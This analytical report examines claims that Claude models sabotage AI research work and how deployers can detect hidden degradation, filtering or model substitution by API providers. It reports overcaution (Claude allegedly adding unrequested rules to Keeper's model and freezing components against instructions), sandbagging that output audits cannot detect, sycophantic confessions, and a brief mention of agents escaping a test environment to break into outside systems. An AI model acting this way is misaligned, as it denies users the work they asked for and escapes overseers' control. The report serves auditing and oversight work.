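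Experiments on sandbagging give little reason to expect that closer analysis of a model's answers would reveal hidden limits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team fine-tune five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions, and asked a second team to identify the underperforming models. The second team could not do so reliably, even though some of its methods examined the models' internals, which API customers cannot access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* explains that tests based on outputs alone are not robust because a model can underperform without leaving any sign of it in its answers or written reasoning.

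A determined outsider might therefore have found an unexplained weakness in the model's AI development work, which OONI would call an anomaly, but confirming interference would have required an admission from Anthropic or a leak. With the visible version, one flagged API request is enough to confirm it, because the refusal includes the reason.

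## The sabotage claims of November 2026

Anthropic initially hid its limit on AI development work and made it visible within days of Fable 5's release, but many developers still distrusted the company five months later. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) says that people at the leading edge of AI have little trust in Anthropic, mainly because of that hidden limit.

In a post on X on 24 November 2026, Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to spoil AI research "at every stage". Schirano runs the startup MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic as a contract engineer. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage, which sends AI research tasks to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Gemini Neon instead of Claude.

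Two days later Astropulse, a developer who works on AI pixel art, posted that they had doubted the claim and then tested it. They reported that a model developed with Claude's help gave worse results after 24,000 training steps than one developed with Gemini Neon's help did after 4,000. The post reached 1.2 million views.

Jake Kozloski, founder of the dating company Keeper, made a different accusation, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) in *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026). He said that Claude had secretly added rules to Keeper's attraction model to make it ignore users' stated preferences about skin colour, and had deliberately broken a model that assesses IQ. He accused Anthropic of imposing its ideology on a paying customer's product. Keeper is a matchmaking business, so a wish to hold back rival AI developers would hardly explain the alleged sabotage.

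### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, answered the claims in several posts on X. Arbus wrote as "we", but according to *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic had issued no formal statement by 28 November. The main denial, quoted in *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), was "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." Arbus accepted that Claude makes mistakes and that other AI agents may find them.

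Arbus also wrote that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research at serving time, except during the first two days of Fable 5 in June, which Arbus called a mistake. Taken literally, this denial is too broad. *Claude-Sabotage* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5's system card describes a safeguard that visibly switches to the older Opus 5 for some chip-programming work. This switch weakens answers at serving time, so Arbus presumably meant that Anthropic no longer weakens them secretly.

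The denial is some evidence against a hidden limit, because an employee who knew of one could expose the denial as false. But it comes from the accused company, and outsiders can't check it directly.

Arbus suggested that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", Anthropic's name for Claude's habit of sticking to rules it made for itself during a long task. Suppose Claude is building a matching model and writes in its notes that skin colour might be a discriminatory criterion. Hours later it might treat the note as a firm requirement and leave the criterion out, although the company had asked for it. The product would then be wrong, even though nobody at Anthropic would have chosen that result for Keeper.

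According to Arbus, overcaution also occurs outside machine learning, in Anthropic's own work, and in models such as Opus 5.5 whose research skills the company did not limit. Arbus advised users to have Claude review its own rules and delete them. Developers can therefore partly test this explanation. Overcaution becomes a more likely cause if deleting such a rule makes the problem disappear in repeated runs, and a less likely one if no such rule appears in Claude's notes, plans or code.

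Overcaution is a better explanation for Kozloski's complaint than for slow training code, which sounds more like an ordinary mistake. Breunig's related explanation is that developers train current models to be proactive, so an agent makes many choices nobody asked for, and the user may see a bad one as sabotage.

### What Anthropic limited in Fable 5.2

Anthropic did limit some of Fable 5.2's research skills, and said so when it released the model. According to the launch post, which Breunig quotes, during training the company held back advances in the skills "that could most directly accelerate AI development". The post's two examples are optimizing kernels for AI chips and improving the architectures of large language models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. In the limited areas, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 perform at about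 the level of Opus 5.5.

The limit is part of the named model, so it is not upstream interference. Unlike the June safeguard, it doesn't target particular requests, so no separate event could trigger a notice.

Under the announced limit, a developer who moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 should see ordinary programming improve while kernels stay about as good as before. Someone who compares Fable 5.2 with Astra or Neon may see a real gap in the limited areas and suspect sabotage, particularly if they missed the launch post. The limit would be a poor explanation if Fable 5.2 were regularly much worse than Opus 5.5 at kernels or regularly ignored instructions.

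The limit's scope is unclear because Anthropic introduced its two examples with the word "including". Astropulse was training an image model, which is neither kernel work nor language model design but uses some of the same skills. Training a model to hold back one skill could also accidentally affect related skills.

Claude's behaviour in Anthropic's own tests might also look like sabotage. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports from the system card that Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. A user who saw this would reasonably conclude that the model had given up. The cause could be the training limit, overcaution or poor working habits, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. Opus 4.8 also tended to stop early on a similar task, which Anthropic attributed to the model's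 habits.

### Claude's confessions

Some developers questioned Claude about its bad work and treated its answer as an admission. Schirano complained that Claude "will admit 'it was a mistake'" but gives no explanation. One would expect the same response after an honest mistake, so it is not a confession of sabotage.

Breunig objects that a model will almost always apologise when someone confronts it after a long and disappointing session, even for a good choice. Models learn to go along with their users, and an angry question about sabotage suggests which answer the user wants.

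The value of a confession depends on how often an innocent model would make the same one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that Claude sabotaged a project. If a guilty model would confess 95% of the time and an innocent one 80% of the time, the probability after a confession is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.059

so the confession raises it from 5% to about 6%. Nobody has measured these rates for the disputed sessions, but a developer could estimate the second one by accusing Claude of sabotaging work that is known to be sound. If Claude confesses just as readily, the original confession is worthless.

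Even a sincere explanation from Claude would be limited. When a developer asks about code from last week, Claude usually has only the files and perhaps the old conversation. It can read them and guess at a reason, as any other reader could. It also has no access to Anthropic's decisions about its training or serving. It can still usefully point to a particular line of code, which the developer can then check.

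### An audit by a rival model

Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects, and it reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow down the developer's tools. Huxiu describes three specific faults from a code audit:

- Claude froze the text conditioning, the part of an image generator that responds to the written prompt, despite an explicit instruction not to. The frozen part could not learn during training.
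- It did not save the embeddings of the captions. The program therefore calculated them again at every step, which wasted time.
- It ran gradient accumulation four to six times in every training step, which slowed the training.

These findings are much better evidence than a confession, because another programmer can read the code and confirm them. The first is the most serious, since Claude appears to have done the opposite of what Astropulse asked. But the audit can show only what the code does, so Gemini's phrase "active decisions" is a guess about intent, and almost every line an agent writes involves a decision.

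The faults also have innocent explanations. Gradient accumulation adds up the corrections from several small batches before changing the model's weights, and programmers often use it when a large batch won't fit in memory. With five small batches, each step takes about five times as long but also uses five times as much data, so whether this was a fault depends on the batch size Astropulse wanted. Saving the embeddings is safe only if the part that produces them stays fixed. Claude may have confused the part it should freeze with the part it should train, which would be a bad but fairly natural mistake.

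The wording of the audit also matters, because a model asked to find sabotage in a large project will probably find something that fits. Google competes with Anthropic, although there's no evidence that Gemini favours its own company when it reviews code. A fair audit would mix projects written by Claude, by Gemini and by people, remove anything that identifies the author, and ask only for a list of faults. If Claude's projects had more serious faults than the others on similar tasks, that would be worth explaining. Including projects with deliberately planted faults would show whether the auditor can tell them from accidental ones.

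### Two projects side by side

Training steps are a poor measure for comparing the two projects, even at 24,000 steps against 4,000. One project may use larger batches, a better learning rate or cleaner data, and any of these can matter more than the number of steps. If Claude did freeze the text conditioning, that error alone could explain much of the difference, because further training would not update the frozen part.

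Comparing one project with one other also can't show how much of the difference is due to luck. Two agents of equal ability would rarely produce equally good models, and Claude's would be the worse one about half the time. Astropulse would need to run both agents on the same project several times, from the same files and instructions, to learn how much the results vary.

Popular posts make this worse, because people with striking results are more likely to publish them. Suppose 1,000 developers tried the same comparison after reading Schirano's post, and chance alone put Claude far behind in 1% of cases. Ten developers would have alarming results to share, and the other 990 might have little reason to post. Astropulse's initial scepticism makes a biased test less likely, but it doesn't remove this selection effect.

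Still, a large difference on a real project is a good reason to investigate, and a developer who is only choosing a tool may not need to know the cause.

### Work logs

A saved session log can show what a finished project doesn't, including whether the developer gave the instruction, whether Claude read it, and which edit violated it. In a long session, the agent's software may shorten the earlier conversation and drop an instruction from what Claude reads. A log can show this, as well as a visible fallback to another model.

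For Keeper, it matters when the skin colour rule entered the code. If Claude first proposed the rule in a plan and then followed that plan, this supports Arbus's explanation. If Claude left the rule out of its summary of the changes, the developer has reason to complain of concealment, whatever the cause. Some developers reported this kind of mismatch, saying the documentation described one training method while the code used another. But the documentation may have been out of date, and the order of the edits would help show whether it was.

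A log can't show what happened inside the model or on Anthropic's servers, so a hidden instruction or steering vector may leave no trace in it. Even Claude's written reasoning is incomplete evidence, since a model can underperform without mentioning it. Logs from many sessions can establish that behaviour changed, as Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code did in the spring, but only with a baseline from before the change.

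### Xinya Du's experiment

The best evidence so far comes from Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas. For *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), Du kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only what Claude Code was told about them. There were three versions of the prompt:

1. The task alone.
2. The task, plus a statement that the code would become training data for a new model.
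3. Both of these, plus a statement that no human would review the output.

Du ran 295 sessions, all with Claude Opus 5.5. Most used KernelBench, a set of tasks in which the model writes GPU kernels to speed up code that uses PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A kernel counted as a success if it compiled, gave correct results on new inputs and ran faster than PyTorch. In the rest, the model had to find a bug that Du had planted in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models.

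| Measure | Task alone | Full framing |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel success rate, first run (8 architectures) | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Kernel sessions that hit the 20-minute limit, first run | 5% | 39% |
| nanoGPT turns per session | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| nanoGPT sessions that found the correct fix | All | All |

The first kernel run seemed to support the accusation. With the full framing, sessions took 42% longer and the success rate fell by 23 percentage points, a relative drop of 25%. According to Huxiu, another researcher then pointed out that Du had overlooked the 1,200-second session limit.

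The time limit can cause a session to fail just because it is slow. The share of sessions that ran out of time rose by 34 points, more than the 23-point fall in the success rate, so the limit could account for the whole fall. In seven of the sessions that ran out of time, Claude had already saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed. The 42% figure probably understates the extra time, because the limit cut off the slowest sessions.

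Du then repeated the experiment on 36 other architectures. The gap in success shrank to 7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better. The interval implies a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so if the framing had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 45% of the time. The middle version of the prompt also did worse than the full framing, which is odd if Claude does poorer work when it believes nobody will check, though this could also be chance.

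This second result is weak evidence that there is no effect. The original 25% loss lies at the edge of the interval, so the repeat doesn't clearly exclude it. Du would need roughly 13 times as much data, or nearly 500 architectures with the same number of sessions each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7%.

The extra effort was more consistent. Claude wrote about a quarter more code in the kernel sessions and took 19% more turns on nanoGPT, although the median time there stayed at 91 to 92 seconds. Du argues that this doesn't look like sandbagging, because the sessions contained more work. The extra work does count against slacking, but it could also be a way to waste a user's time, so it doesn't prove good intentions. A simpler explanation is that Claude checked its work more carefully after reading that the code would train another model, though the customer still pays for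 the additional turns.

### What the experiment could not test

The design's biggest limitation is that all three prompts asked for AI development work. A hidden filter that weakened answers to every request about GPU kernels would affect the plain task as well as the two framed ones, so the comparison would show no difference. Du's experiment can detect a reaction to the stated purpose of the code, but not a general weakness on the subject. Detecting that would require a task unrelated to AI, as in the earlier comparison of language model training with a weather simulation.

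The experiment also used a different model from the one in dispute. Du tested Opus 5.5, but Anthropic limited research skills in Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 has its own visible safeguard for some kernel work, so sessions in which it handed over to Opus 5 would need to be analysed separately. Du tested no other company's models, so the extra turns may be common to many coding agents.

Cornelißen lists further problems. In the first kernel run, comments in the scoring script mentioned the purpose of the study. All three prompts used the same script, but Claude might have reacted to the comments only in combination with the framing. Du had also chosen architectures on which the success rate could still rise or fall, which makes an effect easier to detect but the sample less typical. A commenter on Hacker News suggested testing the statement about human review on its own, with a task unrelated to AI.

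The nanoGPT task, by contrast, was too easy. All 81 sessions found the correct fix, so their quality could hardly differ. If Du divided the sessions evenly, 27 had the full framing. Even with no failures in 27 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, so the test would have missed rare sabotage.

The sessions were also much shorter than the projects people complained about. Arbus described overcaution as a problem of long tasks, in which Claude has time to make rules and become attached to them. There is little chance of observing that in a 20-minute kernel session, and even less when the task is to fix one planted bug.

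The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Schirano's. Claude probably did make serious errors in some projects, and Fable 5.2 is deliberately weaker in some research areas than it might have been. None of the evidence establishes that Anthropic trained Claude to spoil work or secretly weakened these users' answers. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, replied to Arbus that silently making a model worse at tasks that compete with its maker's business is sabotage, and that an open refusal is different. The distinction is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any silent weakening took place in November.

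A more direct test would give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel tasks and the same unrelated programming tasks, running each task many times without stating its purpose. Going by Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5.2 should lead on much of the unrelated work and roughly tie on kernels. If it fell well behind Opus 5.5 on kernels, Anthropic would have to explain a weakness it had not announced.

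## A procedure for telling the causes apart

Attribution begins with collecting evidence while the service still behaves well. A deployer who waits until customers complain has nothing to compare the bad answers with.

### Records to keep in advance

The company with the code-review tool should save its requests exactly as they leave its servers, after its own software has added instructions and settings. The customer's question alone doesn't reproduce what the model received. Each record also needs:

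- the model name that the company requested and the one that the response reports
- the account, region, interface, and host or gateway
- the stop reason, a field that gives the reason an answer ended, and any error code
- the times at which the request went out and the first and last tokens came back
- the provider's identifier for the request

Anthropic puts a unique identifier in every API response and asks customers to quote it when they contact support. OpenAI tells developers to review request ID logging before they go into production.

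The log should cover every attempt, because software often retries without reporting it. Anthropic's Claude Code retries temporary failures up to 10 times, waiting longer each time, before it shows an error. If a log records only the final result, nine failures followed by a success look like one slow answer.

Keeping the raw data is also useful. Niaki and colleagues archived complete traffic records so that they could apply new detection methods to old measurements. A company whose customers send confidential code may have to keep raw data only for its own test requests.

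The company picks a few hundred requests from these records and saves them with graded answers as a fixed test set. The set should include both requests about exploits and ordinary questions about the same code. The company then reruns it on a schedule. Between runs, a cheap monitor can check for general changes, though it would miss a filter on exploits. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks with tied-token prompts at about $0.52 per endpoint per year, on inexpensive endpoints.

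### Working through a complaint

1. Fix the test. Before sending any probes, the company writes down the questions, the number of runs, the grading method and the difference that will count as a result. Otherwise it can keep trying subjects until one looks bad. *API-TAIL*'s developers did this, settling their thresholds and comparisons before they scored any API response. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also freezes the number of queries before any of them goes to the suspect endpoint.

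2. Replay the frozen requests. The company sends them straight to the API, bypassing its current software. If old requests still get good answers while new ones fail, the company's own change is the likely cause. If the old ones fail too, look upstream. A frozen request that names an alias will still reach whatever version is current. For an agent, it's best to replay single steps with the saved tool results, because one different answer early on changes everything after it.

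3. Compare topics. The company runs the exploit questions and their ordinary partners in alternation.

4. Change one thing at a time: the account, the region, the interface, then the host. Trouble that follows the account suggests a restriction on it, and trouble in one region suggests local servers or a local rule. Each comparison should include both kinds of question, since a filter may act only when a flagged account asks about exploits. A difference between hosts is weak evidence by itself. *KBF* cites a finding that ten of 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model were further apart than different models were.

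5. Find a control. For a closed model behind a gateway, this means direct access to the provider. For an open model, the company can run the weights itself, but one local copy with one set of settings is too narrow a control.

6. Ask the provider, and the gateway if there is one. The company should send the identifiers of several bad answers and several good ones, with specific questions. Did a classifier flag this request? Which model version answered it? Did anyone change the hidden instructions that week? A general question about quality invites a general denial. Silence proves little, since a provider may decline to discuss its systems for ordinary commercial reasons.

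Comparing an API with a local copy in step 5 is difficult because honest hosts choose different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* allows for this with a set of 16 to 19 honest configurations. It measures how surprising each answer is to the local model and adjusts the local temperature until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. Then it counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and raises an alarm only if that count exceeds the 95th percentile for every honest configuration. The model developer's own endpoint would have failed this test if the set had not included the penalty settings.

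With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, this test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute model behind 10% of answers in 13 of 16 settings. Allowing for honest variation makes substitution harder to detect, though. When the researchers calibrated two older tests, including Model Equality Testing, to allow the same range of variation, neither could detect 10% substitution at all.

### The signs that each explanation predicts

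| Explanation | Onset | Topic | Wording of refusals | Speed | Spread over accounts and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own change | Follows the company's own release | Depends on the edit | The model's usual wording | Usual, unless prompts or settings changed | Only the company's product; frozen replays stay good |
| Chance | No lasting start | Mostly borderline requests | Varies from run to run | Usual | No pattern; fades with repetition |
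| Provider bug | Often sudden; may come and go | Any | Few refusals; perhaps garbled or broken text | Often erratic | May stick to some users or one host's hardware |
| General silent change | A step, then stable | All, though unevenly | A new but varied style | A new steady level | All accounts at one host |
| Targeted filter | A step, or there from the first day | One topic, or certain accounts | Identical text or an error code; none if it only weakens answers | Very fast if it blocks the question | May follow one account, or one provider's route |

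No single column is enough to identify the cause. Timing is the most tempting clue but one of the weaker ones, because a busy company and a busy provider both change something most weeks. Identical refusals can come from training as well as from a filter. Response speed can help reveal a filter only if the filter acts before the model runs, because one that checks the finished answer saves no time. A frozen replay may also come back faster because the provider has cached the repeated text, so replay times should be compared with those of earlier replays.

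Several causes can also operate at once. Anthropic had three overlapping bugs in August 2025, and a deployer's own fallback setting could easily have been active at the same time.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the tool used to solve 80% of its frozen tasks and the company wants to detect a fall to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the formula used earlier for tied tokens gives

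n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

runs in each arm, so 290 from before the complaint and 290 after. A fall to 60% would need only about 80 per arm, and a fall to 75% about 1,090. If the company already has thousands of old results, the uncertainty in the baseline nearly disappears and about 165 new runs are enough. That alone is a good reason to run the frozen set on a schedule.

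These numbers assume independent runs, so sticky routing is again a reason to start a new conversation for each one.

Finding the cause of a drop in performance takes more runs than detecting the drop. To show that performance on exploit questions fell by 10 points more than on the ordinary questions paired with them, the company needs about 540 runs of each kind before the drop and another 540 of each kind after it. Testing the account, region, interface and host against a common baseline, with a Bonferroni correction for the four comparisons, takes about 410 runs in each of the five arms, or roughly 2,060 in all, for one kind of question. A small company may reasonably decide to switch models instead.

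### Weighing the signs

Suppose repeated runs have ruled out chance, which leaves four explanations. The company starts with a 40% probability for its own change, 30% for a bug, 25% for a general silent change and 5% for a targeted filter. It then finds three signs:

- Only the exploit questions have got worse.
- The frozen replays have got worse too.
- The refusals are identical and arrive unusually fast.

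The likelihood of a sign is the probability of seeing it if a given explanation is true. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Explanation | Start | Likelihoods of the three signs | After the first sign | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own change | 40% | 0.2, 0.02, 0.05 | 42% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Provider bug | 30% | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 8% | 13% | 2% |
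| General silent change | 25% | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 26% | 45% | 12% |
| Targeted filter | 5% | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 24% | 40% | 86% |

Every step multiplies each probability by its likelihood and then rescales the column to add up to 100%. For the filter, the product of the starting probability and the three likelihoods is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0324. The four products add up to about 0.0377, so the filter's final probability is 0.0324 / 0.0377, or about 86%.

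After the first sign, the probability of a filter is only 24%, because the company's own edit could also have affected just one subject and was much more likely to begin with. The replays almost rule out the company's own edit, but they don't help distinguish a filter from a general silent change, since either would worsen the responses to old requests. Most of the evidence for distinguishing those two comes from the refusals.

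The final odds on a filter depend heavily on the starting odds. Together, the three signs multiply the starting odds by about 117 if the other three explanations stay in the same proportions to one another.

| Starting probability of a filter | Probability after all three signs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 20% | 97% |

A starting probability of interference of 20% might suit a question about exploits sent to a provider that has announced a filter on them. For a question about recipes, 0.1% seems high. Two people can therefore disagree in good faith about the same evidence, and when they do, it is useful to debate their starting probabilities.

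The calculation also treats the signs as independent once the cause is known, which is doubtful. If a silent change has affected only exploit questions, the provider has quite possibly retrained the model to refuse them, and the probability of stock refusals is then much higher than 0.1. Raising it to 0.4 lowers the probability of a filter from 86% to 63%.

The likelihood of 0.8 assumes that the filter blocks answers. A filter that weakens them instead, as Fable 5's did at first, produces no refusals to examine. If a company has only vague answers as evidence, its estimate stays near the 40% it had after the second sign, and a general silent change is slightly more likely.

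Even at 86%, about one accusation in seven would be false. The company can raise the anomaly with the provider, but it still hasn't confirmed interference.

### When the provider recognises the test

This procedure assumes that the provider treats probes like any other request. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, answer the matches with the advertised model and answer the rest with a cheaper one. It could also behave better whenever it noticed many repeated prompts.

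A frozen set of the company's own requests looks like ordinary traffic at first, but less so each time it is resent. The company can hold some saved requests in reserve, use each once, and mix them into its normal traffic from its normal account. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* applies the same principle to open models. Its method sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the API only once, generates many answers on a local copy of the model, and ranks the API's answer among the local ones by how unlikely its tokens are. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly over many prompts.

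The company could test directly whether the provider recognises its probes by sending half of them in one burst from a new account and scattering the other half through customer traffic. If the burst scores 80% and the scattered probes 70%, the provider may be recognising tests, although a restriction on the older account would produce the same gap. Repeating the comparison with both halves sent from the same account would help to separate these two explanations.

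Probing can also cause the problem it is meant to detect. Sending 290 questions about exploits in an afternoon could well trip OpenAI's cybersecurity checks and get the account restricted.

### Permission to test

A deployer that grades answers to its usual kinds of requests probably faces little legal risk. Researchers who deliberately probe safeguards face more. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited testing for most sensitive flaws. It also reported cases of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research.

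In the United States, companies could also try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers breaking technical locks. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, some common testing techniques may not violate section 1201, but AI research has no exemption from it. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

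Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer researchers two safe harbors. A legal safe harbor would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect the researchers' accounts and let anyone suspended by mistake appeal. Someone other than the company would have to judge good faith, since a company that decides alone could punish research that embarrasses it. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers and would be responsible for any misuse of the access they granted.

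OpenAI widened its own safe harbor after reading a draft of the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that HackerOne launched a standard promise for companies, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue over good-faith research on its own systems and to waive conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. The statement doesn't expressly promise to leave accounts open, and it binds only the company that adopts it, so a gateway's promise wouldn't protect a researcher from the provider behind it.

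The statement is also a poor fit for tests of hidden interference. It covers research that investigates a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" and whose results are used mainly to improve security or safety. A hidden filter is an intended outcome, and a deployer checking whether it got the model it paid for has a commercial motive. A researcher could argue that secretly weakening a model is a safety flaw, but would be relying on the company to agree.

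*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends safe harbors that protect researchers from lawsuits and suspensions if they disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive data. Companies could offer this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

### What an auditor with inside access could add

Protection from lawsuits doesn't help an outsider determine whether a change was intentional. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt because of rogue employees or bad updates. Users would have seen changed answers in either case. To tell the two causes apart, someone has to read the change records and question the staff.

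More queries may be a poor substitute for that access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors with different resources. In one task, the developer of a small classifier sometimes reported the model's real response to a query and sometimes its response to a different input, and the auditor had to tell which. The simulations varied the number of queries, the size of the auditor's own model and how far the auditor could see into the classifier. Seeing inside the classifier mattered most in this task, but more queries and computing power mattered more when the auditor only had to measure how differently a classifier treated two groups.

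The classifiers were far smaller than a language model, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It does match the problem deployers face. They can detect with 290 runs that answers got worse, but they can't find out who decided to make them worse by doing more runs.

Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors interview staff and see non-public material such as model internals and governance records. They also want continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour, because an audit can go out of date within days. Only at the highest of their four levels of assurance could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, partly because a company could easily leave a small change, such as switching off a safety feature, out of the evidence.

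Outside investigators' access varies widely. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

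METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had better terms. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. According to Neely's *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its offices and internal tools in October. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

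METR's work there concerns the risks of advanced AI, so a customer's complaint about vague code reviews would probably not come up. But an auditor with that kind of access could use a deployer's request identifiers to look up which model answered and whether a classifier had acted, if the company agreed and still had the records.

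## What providers must disclose, and what they should

Claude Fable 5's original limit on AI development work gave customers no sign when it took effect. Anthropic's API labels the visible limit that replaced it "frontier_llm", which any deployer's software can check for. Anthropic chose to add this label and could remove it. Probably no EU or US law requires the company to keep it.

### The refusal signal in Claude's API

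When a safety classifier declines a request, Claude's API returns what looks like a success. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response has the code HTTP 200, which web servers send when a request has worked, and a stop reason of "refusal". It usually also names a policy area:

| Category | What the request could help with | Charged if no output has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or exploits | No |
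| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

The category can also be null, which Anthropic describes as a normal, permanent value for refusals that fit none of the five categories. The signal has still improved since September 2025, when Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* showed only the stop reason, with no category or explanation.

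Deployers can easily miss these refusals because the API returns them with a success code. They don't trigger an alarm that counts errors, and a refused request in a batch comes back marked "succeeded". The company with the code-review tool could have a tenth of its exploit questions refused while its error rate stayed at zero.

Anthropic charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it limits the charge to the three categories in which it measured few false positives. For short prompts, the charge is a weak deterrent. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens. At that price, a refused request of 412 tokens costs 0.4 cents, and an attacker could try 10,000 variants for about $41. An honest developer whose coding agent sends 200,000 tokens at a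 time would pay $2 for each mistaken refusal, before any discount for cached text.

Deployers can ask the API to retry a refused request on another model. The response then names the model that answered and includes a handoff block listing both models and the refusal category. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model. Those turns have no handoff block because no model declined them, so a deployer who counts only the blocks will undercount the fallbacks. The model field and the response's list of attempts still show that the fallback model answered. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so refusals can increase under heavy load even if the filter hasn't changed.

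The signal gives the deployer the policy area, but not which part of the request triggered the classifier or how confident the classifier was. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also distinguishes classifier refusals from those the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text with no label. The signal has no field for a weakened answer. If Anthropic altered an answer and let it finish normally, the response would look like any other, as it did in June. A refusal label therefore proves that a safeguard acted, but safeguards can also act without producing one.

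The label may also depend on the interface. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* shows the same stop reason and category for Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock. However, AWS's *MessageStopEvent*, which describes a Bedrock-specific streaming format, lists stop reasons that include "content_filtered" and "guardrail_intervened" but not "refusal". Software that searches only for "refusal" could miss the same event on another interface.

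### What other providers report

| Service | Block on the question | Block on the answer | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "cyber_policy" or "identifier blocked" error | For some customers, an error in the middle of the stream | Policy area at most; sometimes a warning email |
| Google Cloud | A block reason | A finish reason such as "SAFETY" | Scores by type of harm, if the deployer has turned the filters on |
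| Azure | HTTP 400 error with the code "content_filter" | A finish reason of "content_filter" | The category that triggered the filter |

When OpenAI suspends access because of a customer's earlier traffic, the "cyber_policy" error doesn't identify which requests caused the suspension. OpenAI also warns approved security customers that the model behind an alias can depend on their access, so two customers using the same alias may get different models.

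OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a notice of an extra check doesn't mean OpenAI has found a violation. A customer who disputes repeated blocks should send support the exact message, the model, the time and the request identifier. Safety alerts are another kind of notice, which the deployer has to fetch separately from the response. OpenAI says the alert's reason is null if the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement. One field shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but this "does not confirm that response execution stopped".

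Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists "OTHER" and "BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED" among the possible reasons for a blocked request. A deployer who gets either one learns only that something blocked the request. The adjustable filters are off by default in recent models, and the API returns no scores while they are off. When the model itself writes a refusal, the response has the ordinary finish reason "STOP", as Google Cloud explains for its image models. But Google promises not to update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released, so a deployer who starts to see new refusals on that version can rule out those filters as the cause. The same promise would be very useful from other providers.

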